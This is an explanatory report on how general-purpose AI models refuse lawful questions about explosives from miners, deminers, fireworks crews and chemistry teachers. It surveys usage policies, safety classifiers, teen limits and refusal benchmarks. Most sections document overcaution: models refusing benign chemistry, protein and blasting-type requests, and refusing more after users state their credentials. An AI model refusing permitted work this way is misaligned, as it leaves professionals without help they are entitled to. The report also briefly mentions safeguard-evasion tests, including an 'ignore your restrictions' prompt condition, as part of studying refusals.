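# The cost of weapons-related AI refusals to miners, pyrotechnicians and chemistry educators

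## Lawful work with explosives and the questions it raises

Mines and quarries use explosives to break rock, and demolition contractors use them to bring down chimneys and bridges. Display companies set off fireworks. Clearance teams use explosives to destroy bombs and landmines left by wars, and chemistry teachers use much smaller amounts of fast-burning material in demonstrations. People in all these jobs need information about dangerous substances to do their lawful work. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, decline many questions on the subject because the answers could help someone build a weapon.

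An energetic material is a substance that releases stored chemical energy very quickly. Energetic materials include explosives, propellants (which drive a bullet or a rocket) and pyrotechnic mixtures (which produce the light, smoke and noise of a firework). A refusal occurs when an AI system declines to answer, or a filter blocks its answer, for safety or policy reasons. A poor answer or a reply of "I don't know" is not a refusal.

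A false refusal is the refusal of a question that, by a stated standard, deserved an answer. If someone asks how far spectators must stand from a fireworks display, a refusal is false by almost any standard, since regulators want the public to know. If someone asks how to lay out a quarry blast, a model might be right to refuse an anonymous stranger but wrong to refuse a licensed blaster. Whether refusing the blaster counts as false depends on whether the standard takes account of who is asking.

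### What the five occupations do

*Explosives Workers, Ordnance Handling Experts, and Blasters*, an entry in O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes blasters' work in detail. Mine and quarry blasters examine the ground, choose which commercial product to use and how much, and mark where the drillers should drill. They load the holes, clear everyone from the area, fire the blast and check that every charge went off. They also drive explosives to the site, move and store stock, order more, and keep the records that local and federal law require. Some now fly drones over the site before and after a blast. The job usually requires a high school diploma and a few months to a year of learning from experienced colleagues. Of the workers who answered O*NET's questionnaire, 71% called the consequences of an error extremely serious, and about half reported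 time pressure every day.

Some demolition crews use the same kinds of commercial explosives on buildings that miners use on rock. Most demolition needs only machines, so these crews are a small part of the trade. They often work in towns, close to other people's windows and pipes.

Fireworks and stage-effects operators mostly buy finished devices. Their skill lies in choosing a site, setting up, keeping the audience at a distance, firing in sequence and dealing with any devices that fail to go off. Stage work is similar but on a smaller scale, with performers a few steps from the effect.

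Munitions disposal teams include military and police bomb technicians, commercial contractors who clear old firing ranges, and humanitarian deminers, who return mined land to civilian use. According to the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Innovation Conference Report 2025* (2025), every signal that a deminer confirms with a detector leads to an excavation. Most teams still dig by hand, which takes 15 to 30 minutes each time, and deminers carry out millions of excavations a year. Explosives are their main means of destroying what they find. The report identifies access to explosives, and the regulations on them, as a recurrent obstacle, so deminers may have questions about import permits as well as about mines.

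Energetic materials are a small part of a chemistry teacher's job. Teachers explain why some compounds release so much energy, may demonstrate a rapid combustion, and look after stockrooms where a neglected bottle can become dangerous with age.

### How many people do this work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) put the number of explosives workers, ordnance handling experts and blasters in the United States at 5,100 in May 2025. This yearly count groups rock blasting, explosive demolition and ammunition handling together, and there is no separate American figure for mine blasters or demolition crews.

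The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* breaks down 4,610 explosives workers by industry. Federal, state and local government employed 1,280, many of whom probably handle munitions and never blast rock. Quarries and other nonmetallic mineral mines employed 210, metal mines 170 and coal mines 120, for a total of 500, or about one in nine. Another 700 worked for a group of wholesalers that includes chemical distributors. Some of these wholesalers are probably explosives suppliers that send their own crews to customers' sites, so more people probably blast in mines than are on the mines' payrolls. Demolition crews would mostly be among the 410 who worked for specialty trade contractors, a category that also includes other trades.

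The rise from 4,610 to 5,100 may not be real growth. The earlier estimate had a relative standard error of 4.5%, or about 200 people either way, and the later one is also subject to error. Both figures omit the self-employed, including blasters who work alone under their own name, and military occupations, including bomb disposal specialists.

The American survey lists roughly 830 occupations but has no separate title for fireworks and stage-effects operators. Adding one would only partly solve the problem, because much of the work is seasonal, freelance or voluntary, and a survey of employers would miss a large share of it.

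The Bureau's 2026 release reports 19,980 chemistry teachers at colleges and universities in May 2025. It also reports 1,065,210 secondary school teachers, excluding special and vocational education, but does not divide them by subject, so there is no figure for school chemistry teachers, who are probably the larger group.

Figures for humanitarian deminers come from individual countries and organisations. Nick Pond, who heads mine action at the UN mission in Afghanistan, told journalists in December 2025 that about 1,300 people worked in demining there, down from 15,000 in 2011. UN News (2025) attributes the fall to a lack of funding. In Ukraine, the charity HALO Trust employs 1,350 nationals, according to Kiprinform's *HALO Trust uses AI and remote machinery to speed up demining efforts*, which is equal to a quarter of the American blasting workforce. A world total would require such figures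 for each of the nearly 70 countries that GICHD lists as affected by landmines and cluster munitions.

Even including the people these counts miss, the specialist groups are small compared with chatbot users overall. A company that looks only at its average refusal rate could overlook a serious problem among blasters or deminers, because their questions would barely change the average.

### Three classes of question

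This work raises three kinds of questions. Safety questions are about hazards, storage, transport, law, first aid or accident prevention. Operating questions are about planning or carrying out licensed work with commercially made explosives or fireworks, or about disposing of munitions. Formulation questions are about making or altering an energetic material. The examples below are all safety or operating questions.

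| Occupation | A safety question | An operating question |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and quarry blasters | What ground vibration limit applies at the nearest house? | The last blast came close to the limit. What should we review before the next one? |
| Demolition crews | May unused explosives stay on site overnight, and in what kind of store? | Who should confirm that the exclusion zone is empty before firing? |
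| Fireworks and stage-effects operators | How far back must the audience stand? | How should the site layout change if the wind turns towards the crowd? |
| Munitions disposal teams | Which authority must we notify about a newly found shell, and how soon? | In what order should a team deal with several finds in one field? |
| Chemistry teachers | What are the hazards of this combustion demonstration, and does the class need a screen? | Seldom arises, since teachers rarely use commercial explosives |

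Public rules answer many safety questions. At the GICHD conference, the Portuguese arm of Orica, a supplier of mining explosives, explained that European Union law requires a unique code on every unit of commercial explosive, with further codes on the box and the pallet. That rule fully answers a storekeeper who asks whether a label on the box is enough. The answer doesn't help a would-be bomb-maker, and it might discourage theft.

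Operating questions are harder to sort. The vibration limit near a house is a number in a permit or regulation, but changing a blast to stay under it is engineering, and a useful answer would discuss how the charges are arranged. A blaster would naturally ask about both in one message. The class of a question also doesn't establish who is asking, since a licensed operator can ask about formulation and someone with bad intentions can ask about storage.

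Most of these groups mainly need answers about safety and operation. O*NET lists 28 tasks for blasters. Several involve loading or connecting explosives, but none consists of devising an explosive or changing its composition. Crews who buy finished fireworks are in the same position. This is an inference from their duties, not from records of the questions they ask. A blaster may also ask what is in a product and why it behaves as it does out of curiosity, for a training course or during an accident investigation.

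Lawful need for formulation answers belongs mostly to other people: manufacturers of explosives and fireworks, research chemists, and forensic laboratories. There are exceptions inside the five groups:

- Some mines have bulk explosive blended on site, under a manufacturer's controls, instead of taking delivery of a finished product.
- Some display companies make their own fireworks as well as firing them.
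- Golden West, a demining organisation, runs what GICHD calls an explosive harvesting programme in Cambodia, which recovers explosive from old munitions so that clearance teams can use it again.
- Some university chemists teach or study energetic materials directly.

School demonstrations are an awkward case because questions about safety and formulation can overlap. A teacher who asks how to prepare the mixture is asking about formulation, since this means making an energetic material, even in a small amount for a familiar experiment. Asking what could go wrong is a safety question, but a precise answer may depend on exactly what the mixture contains.

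### Evidence that these groups use AI models

There is plenty of AI in blasting and mine clearance, but most documented uses involve specialised software. There is little direct evidence of blasters or deminers asking general-purpose chatbots technical questions.

In *Unlocking the Value of Drilling and Blasting Data Through AI Integration*, a paper for the International Society of Explosives Engineers, Cefalo and Valenzuela (2026) argue that mines collect drilling logs, vibration records and measurements of broken rock largely out of routine and make little use of them. They propose using AI to predict a blast's outcome early enough for engineers to correct the plan. *Applying artificial intelligence and the cloud to optimise blast designs*, a 2025 conference paper, presents a system that generates the main parts of a blast design in minutes and leaves the engineer to adjust them. In *BME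 Reimagines Mining by Turning Data Into Value*, the software manager of the explosives supplier BME told Mining Focus Africa that the company has deployed a model trained on mining data that covers the stages from surveying to hauling, including blast design.

These products handle quite sensitive operating questions inside software that a company buys for its own engineers. A public chatbot's refusals would affect them only if the vendor had built on the same general-purpose model. They also give well-equipped mines another source for some of the answers a chatbot might withhold. A small quarry contractor without such software has fewer alternatives.

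Evidence on conversational language models is sparser. Gyngell and Culvenor wrote in *Practical Applications of Large Language Models in Mining*, some time after ChatGPT's release, that most mining companies had yet to find practical uses for the technology in their operations. Both are executives at companies in or around the industry, so they had no obvious reason to understate demand. Adoption may well have changed since then. McGuire, Haas and Simpson (2025), in *Worker-Centered Safety Training with Generative AI*, present a case study from mine safety training, which is close to the safety class of question but concerns mineworkers in general rather than blasters.

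Mine action has a similar pattern. Participants at the GICHD conference heard about AI-assisted analysis of drone images in Ukraine and about tools that scan social media to help target safety messages. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre, with the technology company NEC and Japan's development agency, has built a system that uses data on roads, waterways, elevation, population and past finds to predict where mines are likely to be. Its predictions matched real mine locations more than 90% of the time, but field validation was still under way. None of these applications requires a model to answer questions about how munitions work.

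The clearest documented use of general-purpose language models in any of the five occupations also comes from Cambodia. *TextMineX* (Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues, 2025) used models to turn the Centre's reports into short structured facts that agencies could store and share. The team chose five recent reports, totalling 233 pages, and drew 100 prompts at random from the 2,520 generated from them. A human annotator checked the first round of machine output to build a reference set of 1,095 facts, and the team scored five models against it. The best were Llama3-70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with almost identical scores. The team believed this was the first use of language models to extract knowledge in humanitarian mine action, and stressed that nobody uses the system to locate mines.

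The main text of the paper mentions no refusals, although all the material was about landmines and cluster munitions. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model also kept to the required output format more than 95% of the time, which would be difficult for a model that often refused to answer. These results are mildly reassuring, but the format score may have excluded prompts that produced no facts, and newer models have since replaced both systems. Extracting facts from a progress report is also a much milder request than asking how to dispose of a damaged shell.

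None of these studies covers demolition crews, fireworks operators or chemistry teachers. Teachers probably use chatbots the most of the five groups, since chatbots are well suited to writing lesson plans and worksheets, but very little of that work involves energetic materials. O*NET's list of workplace software for blasters includes Word, Excel and Outlook alongside specialist blast calculators. This is modest evidence that blasters do the kind of office work for which people in many jobs already use chatbots. Their first questions to a chatbot may well be about a storage record or a letter to the neighbours rather than the blast itself.

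## How a lawful question comes to be refused

Suppose a licensed blaster at a small quarry asks a chatbot, "Our last blast came close to the vibration limit at the nearest house. What should we review before the next one?" This is an operating question, and a proper answer has to discuss the explosive charges.

Several things can stop a blaster from getting an answer to a lawful question. The AI company's written rules may forbid the answer. The model may decline because of its training, even if the rules allow an answer. A separate filter may block the question or cut the answer short. If several messages look suspicious, the company may restrict the blaster's account. There are no published figures on how often any of these happens to blasters, so the evidence comes from company documents and experiments in other fields.

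### The written rules

A usage policy is an AI company's published rules on what people may do with its products. The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials". Earlier in the document, Anthropic states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided that the use complies with the policy. Because of that condition, the statement does not relax the ban on explosives. A quarry may therefore be able to use Claude for its payroll and its letters to neighbours, but not for blasting.

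It is unclear whether the weapons clause covers the blaster's question. Changing a blast's layout may not count as designing an explosive, since the crew uses the factory-made product unaltered. Another item in the same list seems more likely to cover it. That item forbids people to acquire, operate, deploy or plan the deployment of "explosive or improvised explosive devices". It mainly concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic probably had bombs in mind. Read literally, though, it covers the blaster's work, because a loaded blast hole is an explosive device and the blaster plans its use.

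Other parts of Anthropic's policy make exceptions for lawful work. Security researchers may attack computer systems with the owner's authorisation, and the ban on acquiring or selling weapons applies only to illegal deals. The items on explosives have no such exception. Anthropic can agree different terms with some government customers, which might help a police bomb squad but not a private quarry.

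OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, bars "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). The rule covers explosives only as a kind of weapon, so it arguably does not apply to a charge used to break limestone.

In its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google tells users not to engage in "dangerous or illegal activities". Blasting is dangerous, but most of Google's examples concern crime or abuse. Google's separate *Policy guidelines* for the Gemini app list "guides for building weapons" among the outputs the app should avoid. Search Engine Journal reports that Google allows some exceptions to the prohibited use policy.

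Google's wording is probably the most favorable to the blaster, and Anthropic's the least. But the wording may be a poor guide to which chatbot will answer the question, because the model's training decides most cases.

### Alarming words and missing context

Developers train a model with examples and with guidance more detailed than the usage policy until it tends to answer some requests and decline others. The model does not normally look up the policy when a message arrives, so its behavior can lag behind the rules. OpenAI revised its guidance for models in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) links to a report that the company's current models do not yet fully reflect the revision.

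Training can also produce something between an answer and a refusal. In *Our commitment to community safety*, a post from April 2026, OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to discuss neutral questions about violence while leaving out "detailed, operational instructions that could facilitate harm". A model that did the same with quarrying questions might tell the blaster to check the vibration records and call the explosives supplier, but leave out anything about the charges. The reply would look helpful, and someone counting refusals could easily miss that it withheld what the blaster needed.

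A single word can change whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that open-weight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. When the team added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all eight models had previously answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points.

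Blasters can hardly avoid alarming words, since "blast", "charge" and "detonator" are ordinary terms in their trade. But Zhang and colleagues did not test questions from blasters. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

OpenAI notes that a request that seems ordinary on its own may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. That is a good reason to consider the whole conversation, but doing so could count against an honest user. A blaster might spend ten minutes drafting a reply to a neighbour who keeps complaining, then ask about the next blast near that neighbour's house. A model could misread this as a plan to harm the neighbour over a grudge. If the blaster starts a new chat instead, the model has no permit, site plan or earlier discussion to show that the question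 is routine.

### Claims the model cannot check

The natural response to a refusal is to explain who you are, but a model can't check a claim like "I am a licensed blaster". Claims of authority have even made some small models refuse more often.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 requests that look alarming but are harmless, with 200 each for violence, sexual content, harm, illegality and unethical conduct. They tested four open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each. Each model received every request on its own, then with an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and then with one in which the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. A further version told the model to ignore its usual restrictions, a common way of trying to get round safeguards.

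Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often when a request included either claim of authority. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests when they included no claim, and adding either claim barely changed that number. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim of authority than after an open instruction to drop their restrictions.

The size of the effect depended heavily on language. In French, the supreme court claim raised Llama's refusals from 165 to 461 out of 1,000, and Apertus's from 14 to 250. In German, Apertus's refusals rose only from 19 to 31. The team checked some of the German answers by hand and confirmed that the model was complying.

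The opening lines claimed authority but also added words about lawyers, clients and official cases, which might themselves suggest crime. The experiment had no neutral opening line of similar length, so it can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the extra words. This matters for blasters, whose introductions would add different words, some of them more alarming. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses indirect refusals.

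The findings of Kucherenko and colleagues may not apply to the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The team ran small models on its own computer, partly because legal work is confidential and partly because an online service's filters could have distorted the results. A larger model might make better use of an honest explanation, but it might also have had more training against people who invent credentials. There is a little evidence that the effect extends beyond law. The team cites a 2026 cybersecurity study by Campbell and colleagues, who also found more refusals when users stated that they had authorisation. In a separate test on one 4-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues found that adding words associated with authorisation, education or professional work did not reduce refusals.

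Ignoring a user's claim to hold a licence would be defensible, since a bomb-maker could make the same claim. Treating the claim as a warning sign makes sense only if people with bad intentions make it more often than honest users do. Some people with bad intentions probably do claim a licence, but many blasters would too after a first refusal.

### Classifiers on the question and the answer

Even if the model would answer, a classifier may prevent it. This separate model checks prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the best-documented example, Anthropic's system.

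The "constitution" in the title is a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. Anthropic gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example questions and answers, some in other languages and some imitating known attempts to evade safeguards. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

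In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of attempts to evade Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

Anthropic described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A first check that needs little computation screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which considers the question and the answer together. A false alarm at the first check therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the answer. Considering the answer should also help with ambiguous questions, because a harmless answer can show that a worrying question was innocent. The published refusal rate on ordinary traffic is 0.05% of requests.

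The two papers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and give no separate rate for conventional explosives, so neither figure measures how often questions about quarry blasting are refused. Anthropic's usage policy mentions real-time safeguards in "select domains" and names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for explosives. A blaster therefore can't tell from the policy whether a classifier screens blasting questions. Chemistry teachers may be more likely to be refused, because lessons on toxic gases or reactive compounds come closer to chemical weapons, the subject on which Anthropic did much of its testing.

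Blasting is also too small a trade to show up in such averages. If one message in 100,000 were about blasting, a classifier could block every blasting message and raise the overall rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

A classifier can add wrongful refusals to the model's own. Suppose, for illustration, that a model declines 6% of blasters' lawful questions and a classifier would block 2%. The total stays at 6% if the classifier would block only questions that the model already declines, and reaches 8% if the two never refuse the same question. The total would probably lie between these figures, because the same alarming words can trigger both systems.

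### Warnings, suspensions and reports to the police

So far the blaster has been refused one answer. The provider could also suspend the account, and the blaster would then get no answers at all, even about invoices and storage records.

Anthropic may warn people it suspects of breaking the rules, slow down their access, or suspend or close their accounts. It states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", which should reassure a blaster who has been refused once. It doesn't disclose how many blocks would prompt a closer look.

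Google describes a similar mix of automated detection and human review in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that trained OpenAI staff review automated flags in context. The company contacts the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which it did more than 200 times between July and September 2026. OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that an account may be paused after several such endings.

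A quarry question should rarely get that far, because a human reviewer who reads the whole conversation is more likely than a word-sensitive model to recognise routine work, and an attacker would have little reason to ask about vibration limits. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how often its reviewers are wrong. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many of the 200 referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans.

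### Limits for teenagers

Most false refusals are mistakes, but OpenAI has also chosen to refuse some harmless questions. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, starting within weeks. The limit covers weapons in general, not only firearms. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it applies even when a question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Teenagers can still ask about preventing violence, according to EconoTimes.

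The wording of a question often doesn't show whether the teenager asking it is curious or dangerous, and few people under 18 need practical weapons information for work. A blanket rule therefore does less harm among teenagers than it would among adults, and OpenAI has evidently judged that harm acceptable. News coverage of the announcement includes no estimate of how many harmless questions the rule will block.

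Some adults will face the same limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the company estimates whether an account is likely to belong to someone under 18. Constantin notes that adults mistakenly classified as teenagers can confirm their age through an outside verification company. This would solve the problem for a misclassified blaster, but it requires an identity check.

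The coverage does not mention chemistry lessons, and a sensible reading of the rule would not restrict them. A similar rule for energetic materials would be harder to apply. Pupils could presumably still learn why some reactions release energy quickly, since that is theory. They would probably lose access to practical details of a demonstration they had just watched, which they might need for a written report. Questions about what could go wrong would again be difficult, since they can overlap with questions about formulation.

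Pupils have teachers and textbooks, so many of these refusals would only inconvenience them. But a pupil planning to try something at home may be the one who most needs a warning, and is unlikely to ask a teacher. A rule that withheld recipes but always allowed hazard warnings would avoid the worst of these refusals.

### Three standards for calling a refusal false

Whether OpenAI's limits produce any false refusals depends on whether the standard is the law, the company's own policy or expected harm.

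By the legal standard, a refusal is false if the company could lawfully have answered and the user could lawfully have used the answer. American federal law forbids people to distribute information on making or using explosives if they intend it to further a violent federal crime, or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 goes further by making it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but it allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which would presumably cover licensed quarry work. Under either law, nearly every refusal that blasters meet would count as false, and so would many refusals of formulation questions. But both laws depend on purpose, which a chatbot can't check, and a company has no general legal duty to answer.

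The policy standard asks whether the company's own rules allowed the answer, which helps show whether a product works as its maker intended. However, a company could improve its score by widening its prohibitions, because refusals once counted as false would then count as correct. People and models can also disagree about what the rules mean. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's detailed guidance for its models. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The team had chosen scenarios in which values conflict, so agreement is probably higher on everyday questions, but that may not hold for a blaster's question, which is unusual for a chatbot.

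The expected harm standard compares what an answer would do for honest users with what it would do for dangerous ones. Let *p* be the share of people sending a particular message who mean harm, and *B* the benefit of an answer to an honest user. Let *u* be the amount by which the answer raises a malicious user's chance of carrying out an attack, given what they could find elsewhere, and *H* the harm from that attack. Answering does more good than harm when:

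(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *u* × *H*

A refusal is false whenever this condition holds. For a question about labelling boxes, *u* is close to zero, so refusing is false whoever asks. For a formulation question, *u* may be large enough that even a tiny *p* justifies refusal. A reliable credential would lower *p*, so a refusal that is right for a stranger can be wrong for a licensed blaster. This standard comes closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody has good estimates of *p* or *u*.

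The standards agree on easy questions and diverge on the rest:

| Question | False by law? | False by company policy? | False by expected harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storekeeper asks whether a label on the box is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blaster asks what to review after a blast close to the vibration limit | Yes | Unclear at Anthropic, probably at OpenAI and Google | Probably |
| A teacher asks how to prepare a demonstration mixture | Usually | Probably not at Anthropic | Depends on the mixture |
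| A curious 16-year-old asks for practical details about a weapon | Usually | Not under OpenAI's new limits | Depends on how much the details would help an attacker |

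## How often lawful questions are refused, and how to measure it for these occupations

Nobody has published the rate at which AI models refuse lawful questions about explosives work, and there appears to be no test built from the questions of blasters, fireworks operators or chemistry teachers. In 2026, researchers measured refusals in chemistry, biology and military work. Their results vary too much between models and subjects to be used as an estimate for explosives work, but most of their methods would work for measuring refusals there.

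The closest thing to direct evidence is a single example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to handle risky requests. The example is a question about the electrical side of firing pyrotechnic effects. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures and referred people working on professional displays to the standards for their trade. A fireworks operator or someone building a bomb could have asked the question. OpenAI labels it "dual-use", meaning that the answer has both lawful and harmful uses.

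In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) came closer to a usable design. They paired 1,235 harmful prompts with harmless ones that used similar keywords, then counted how many of the harmless ones each model refused. Of these pairs, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. However, specialists in attacking AI systems wrote the prompts, so the harmless ones are not a sample of what people in the explosives trades ask.

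### How to score refusals

*OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition of over-refusal, another name for false refusal. A model over-refuses when it declines although "a safe and plausible answer is possible". One example is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The false refusal rate is a simple fraction:

false refusal rate = refused questions that deserved an answer ÷ all questions that deserved an answer

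A model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero, even if it would also help a bomb-maker. Testers therefore add dangerous questions and measure the correct refusal rate, which is the share of those questions that the model refuses. Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests, combines the two rates:

J = correct refusal rate − false refusal rate

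A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses harmless and dangerous questions equally often scores 0, and one that refuses harmless questions more often scores below 0. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, uses the same statistic under the name "refusal quality".

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, multiply instead of subtracting. Their index is the square root of the share of benign requests that the model helps with, times the share of controlled targets that it refuses:

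A = √((1 − false refusal rate) × correct refusal rate)

The two scores often rank models in the same order, but they can disagree, as these invented cases illustrate:

| A model that refuses | J | onepot's index |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Half of all questions, at random | 0 | 50% |
| 10% of harmless and 90% of dangerous questions | 0.8 | 90% |
| 40% of harmless and 100% of dangerous questions | 0.6 | 77% |
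| 0% of harmless and 60% of dangerous questions | 0.6 | 77% |

J is the better guide to whether a model can tell the two kinds of question apart, since random guessing scores zero. But a blaster can't tell from either score how often a model will refuse lawful questions. The models in the last two rows score the same on both measures, yet one refuses 40% of lawful questions and the other refuses none. Both scores also give the two kinds of mistake equal weight, although answering a bomb-maker and refusing a quarry manager are not equally harmful. A test for an occupation should therefore publish the two underlying rates as well as any combined score.

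### Requests to make molecules

Wang and colleagues work at onepot AI, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory. In one part of their benchmark, they asked models how to synthesise 282 molecules: 50 benign ones, 32 explosives, and 50 each of poisons, controlled drugs, chemical warfare agents and substances banned in sport. They identified each molecule in up to four ways, including its common name and its catalogue number. They tested 11 models, most of them at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

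Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the benign targets and nearly all the other targets. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost none of the targets, even the explosives. At high effort, averaged over the four ways of identifying a molecule, Claude Fable 5 refused 39% of benign targets, GPT-5.5 refused 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 6%. The other seven models refused 2% or less.

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 nevertheless have almost the same index, about 85% and 84%, because Fable 5 refused more benign requests but also more controlled ones. The benign refusal rates would therefore be much more useful to a chemist choosing between the two models. The index covers only one of the four ways of identifying a molecule, so it doesn't exactly match the averages above.

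The refusal rates also leave out "partial disclosures", which Wang and colleagues recorded when a model began to explain the chemistry and then refused, or when the provider's safety system cut it off. For an honest user, these responses may be little better than a refusal. At low effort, 32% of Fable 5's responses to benign targets were partial disclosures, and it cleanly refused 26% of the benign targets that remained in the calculation. Roughly half of the benign requests therefore did not get a complete answer.

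Another part of the benchmark has 800 routine questions about molecules, such as how much one weighs or how many rings it has. None are about how to make anything. Fable 5 refused 38 of the questions at low effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high, or about 5% to 9%.

Most of these refusals concerned biologics, the large molecules that make up many modern medicines. At high effort, Fable 5 scored 60% on biologics when refusals counted as wrong answers. When the team passed the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 5, the combined score was 95%. Opus 5 could add marks only on questions that Fable 5 had refused, so Fable 5 must have refused at least about 35% of the biologics questions, compared with 9% of the whole set. Someone who worked only with biologics would therefore have been refused far more often than the overall rate suggests.

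None of this measures false refusals in blasting. The benchmark counts refusal as the correct response for every explosive, so refusing all 32 improves a model's score. All of its requests about explosives are also formulation questions, which blasters and fireworks crews seldom need to ask. Wang and colleagues found that explosives and chemical warfare agents generally drew the most caution, but they did not test whether that caution extends to questions about ground vibration.

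The wording effects are more likely to carry over. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 53% of controlled targets when the request gave the structure as a line of text, and 86% when it gave a catalogue number. For several other models, the refusal rate changed by 15 to 20 percentage points depending on how the request identified the molecule. People in the explosives trades also use several names for the same thing, including brand names, regulatory classes and site slang, so a test should include some questions in more than one wording.

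### Matched questions in biology

A model may refuse one question and answer another because they differ in danger, wording or type of task. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of danger. They wrote 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stayed the same while the protein changed. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, the borderline version used one from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

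They gave each of 19 models every prompt five times. Three other models rated each response on a scale of full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal and direct refusal, with a separate category for empty or irrelevant replies. They also wrote 15 clearly dangerous prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse.

Applied Scientific Intelligence's leaderboard for its own *RefusalBench* test lists nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. These models refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the benign prompts. So a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing most harmless ones, at least in this field.

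*SSP-Bench* (2026), a broader safety test, found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones that are close to the line. The rank correlation was strong (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Grok's result suggests that this tendency has exceptions.

The paper's results for six of the models show how much the choice of dangerous questions affects J:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Clearly dangerous prompts refused | J using dual-use prompts | J using clearly dangerous prompts |
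|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro does very poorly on one version of J and very well on the other. It recognised open requests for help with harm, but mostly did not refuse protein-design tasks solely because the protein was hazardous. Whether it should have refused them is debatable, because the dual-use prompts kept a legitimate research setting. The equivalent dispute in explosives work would be over operating questions that either a licensed blaster or an attacker could ask.

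Weidener and colleagues ranked task types in advance by how directly someone could act on the output, and models refused the more practical tasks more often. On benign human proteins, Anthropic's four models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable, though the last group contained only three sets of prompts. No one has tested whether the same pattern holds for explosives, but if it does, models would refuse operating questions much more often than questions about regulations.

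Refusal rates can also change abruptly between versions, so a quarry's test of a chatbot may be out of date within months. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, both refused every dual-use prompt, but the share of benign prompts refused rose from 33% to 77%. Legitimate researchers therefore got fewer answers, with no measured gain in safety. On the later leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

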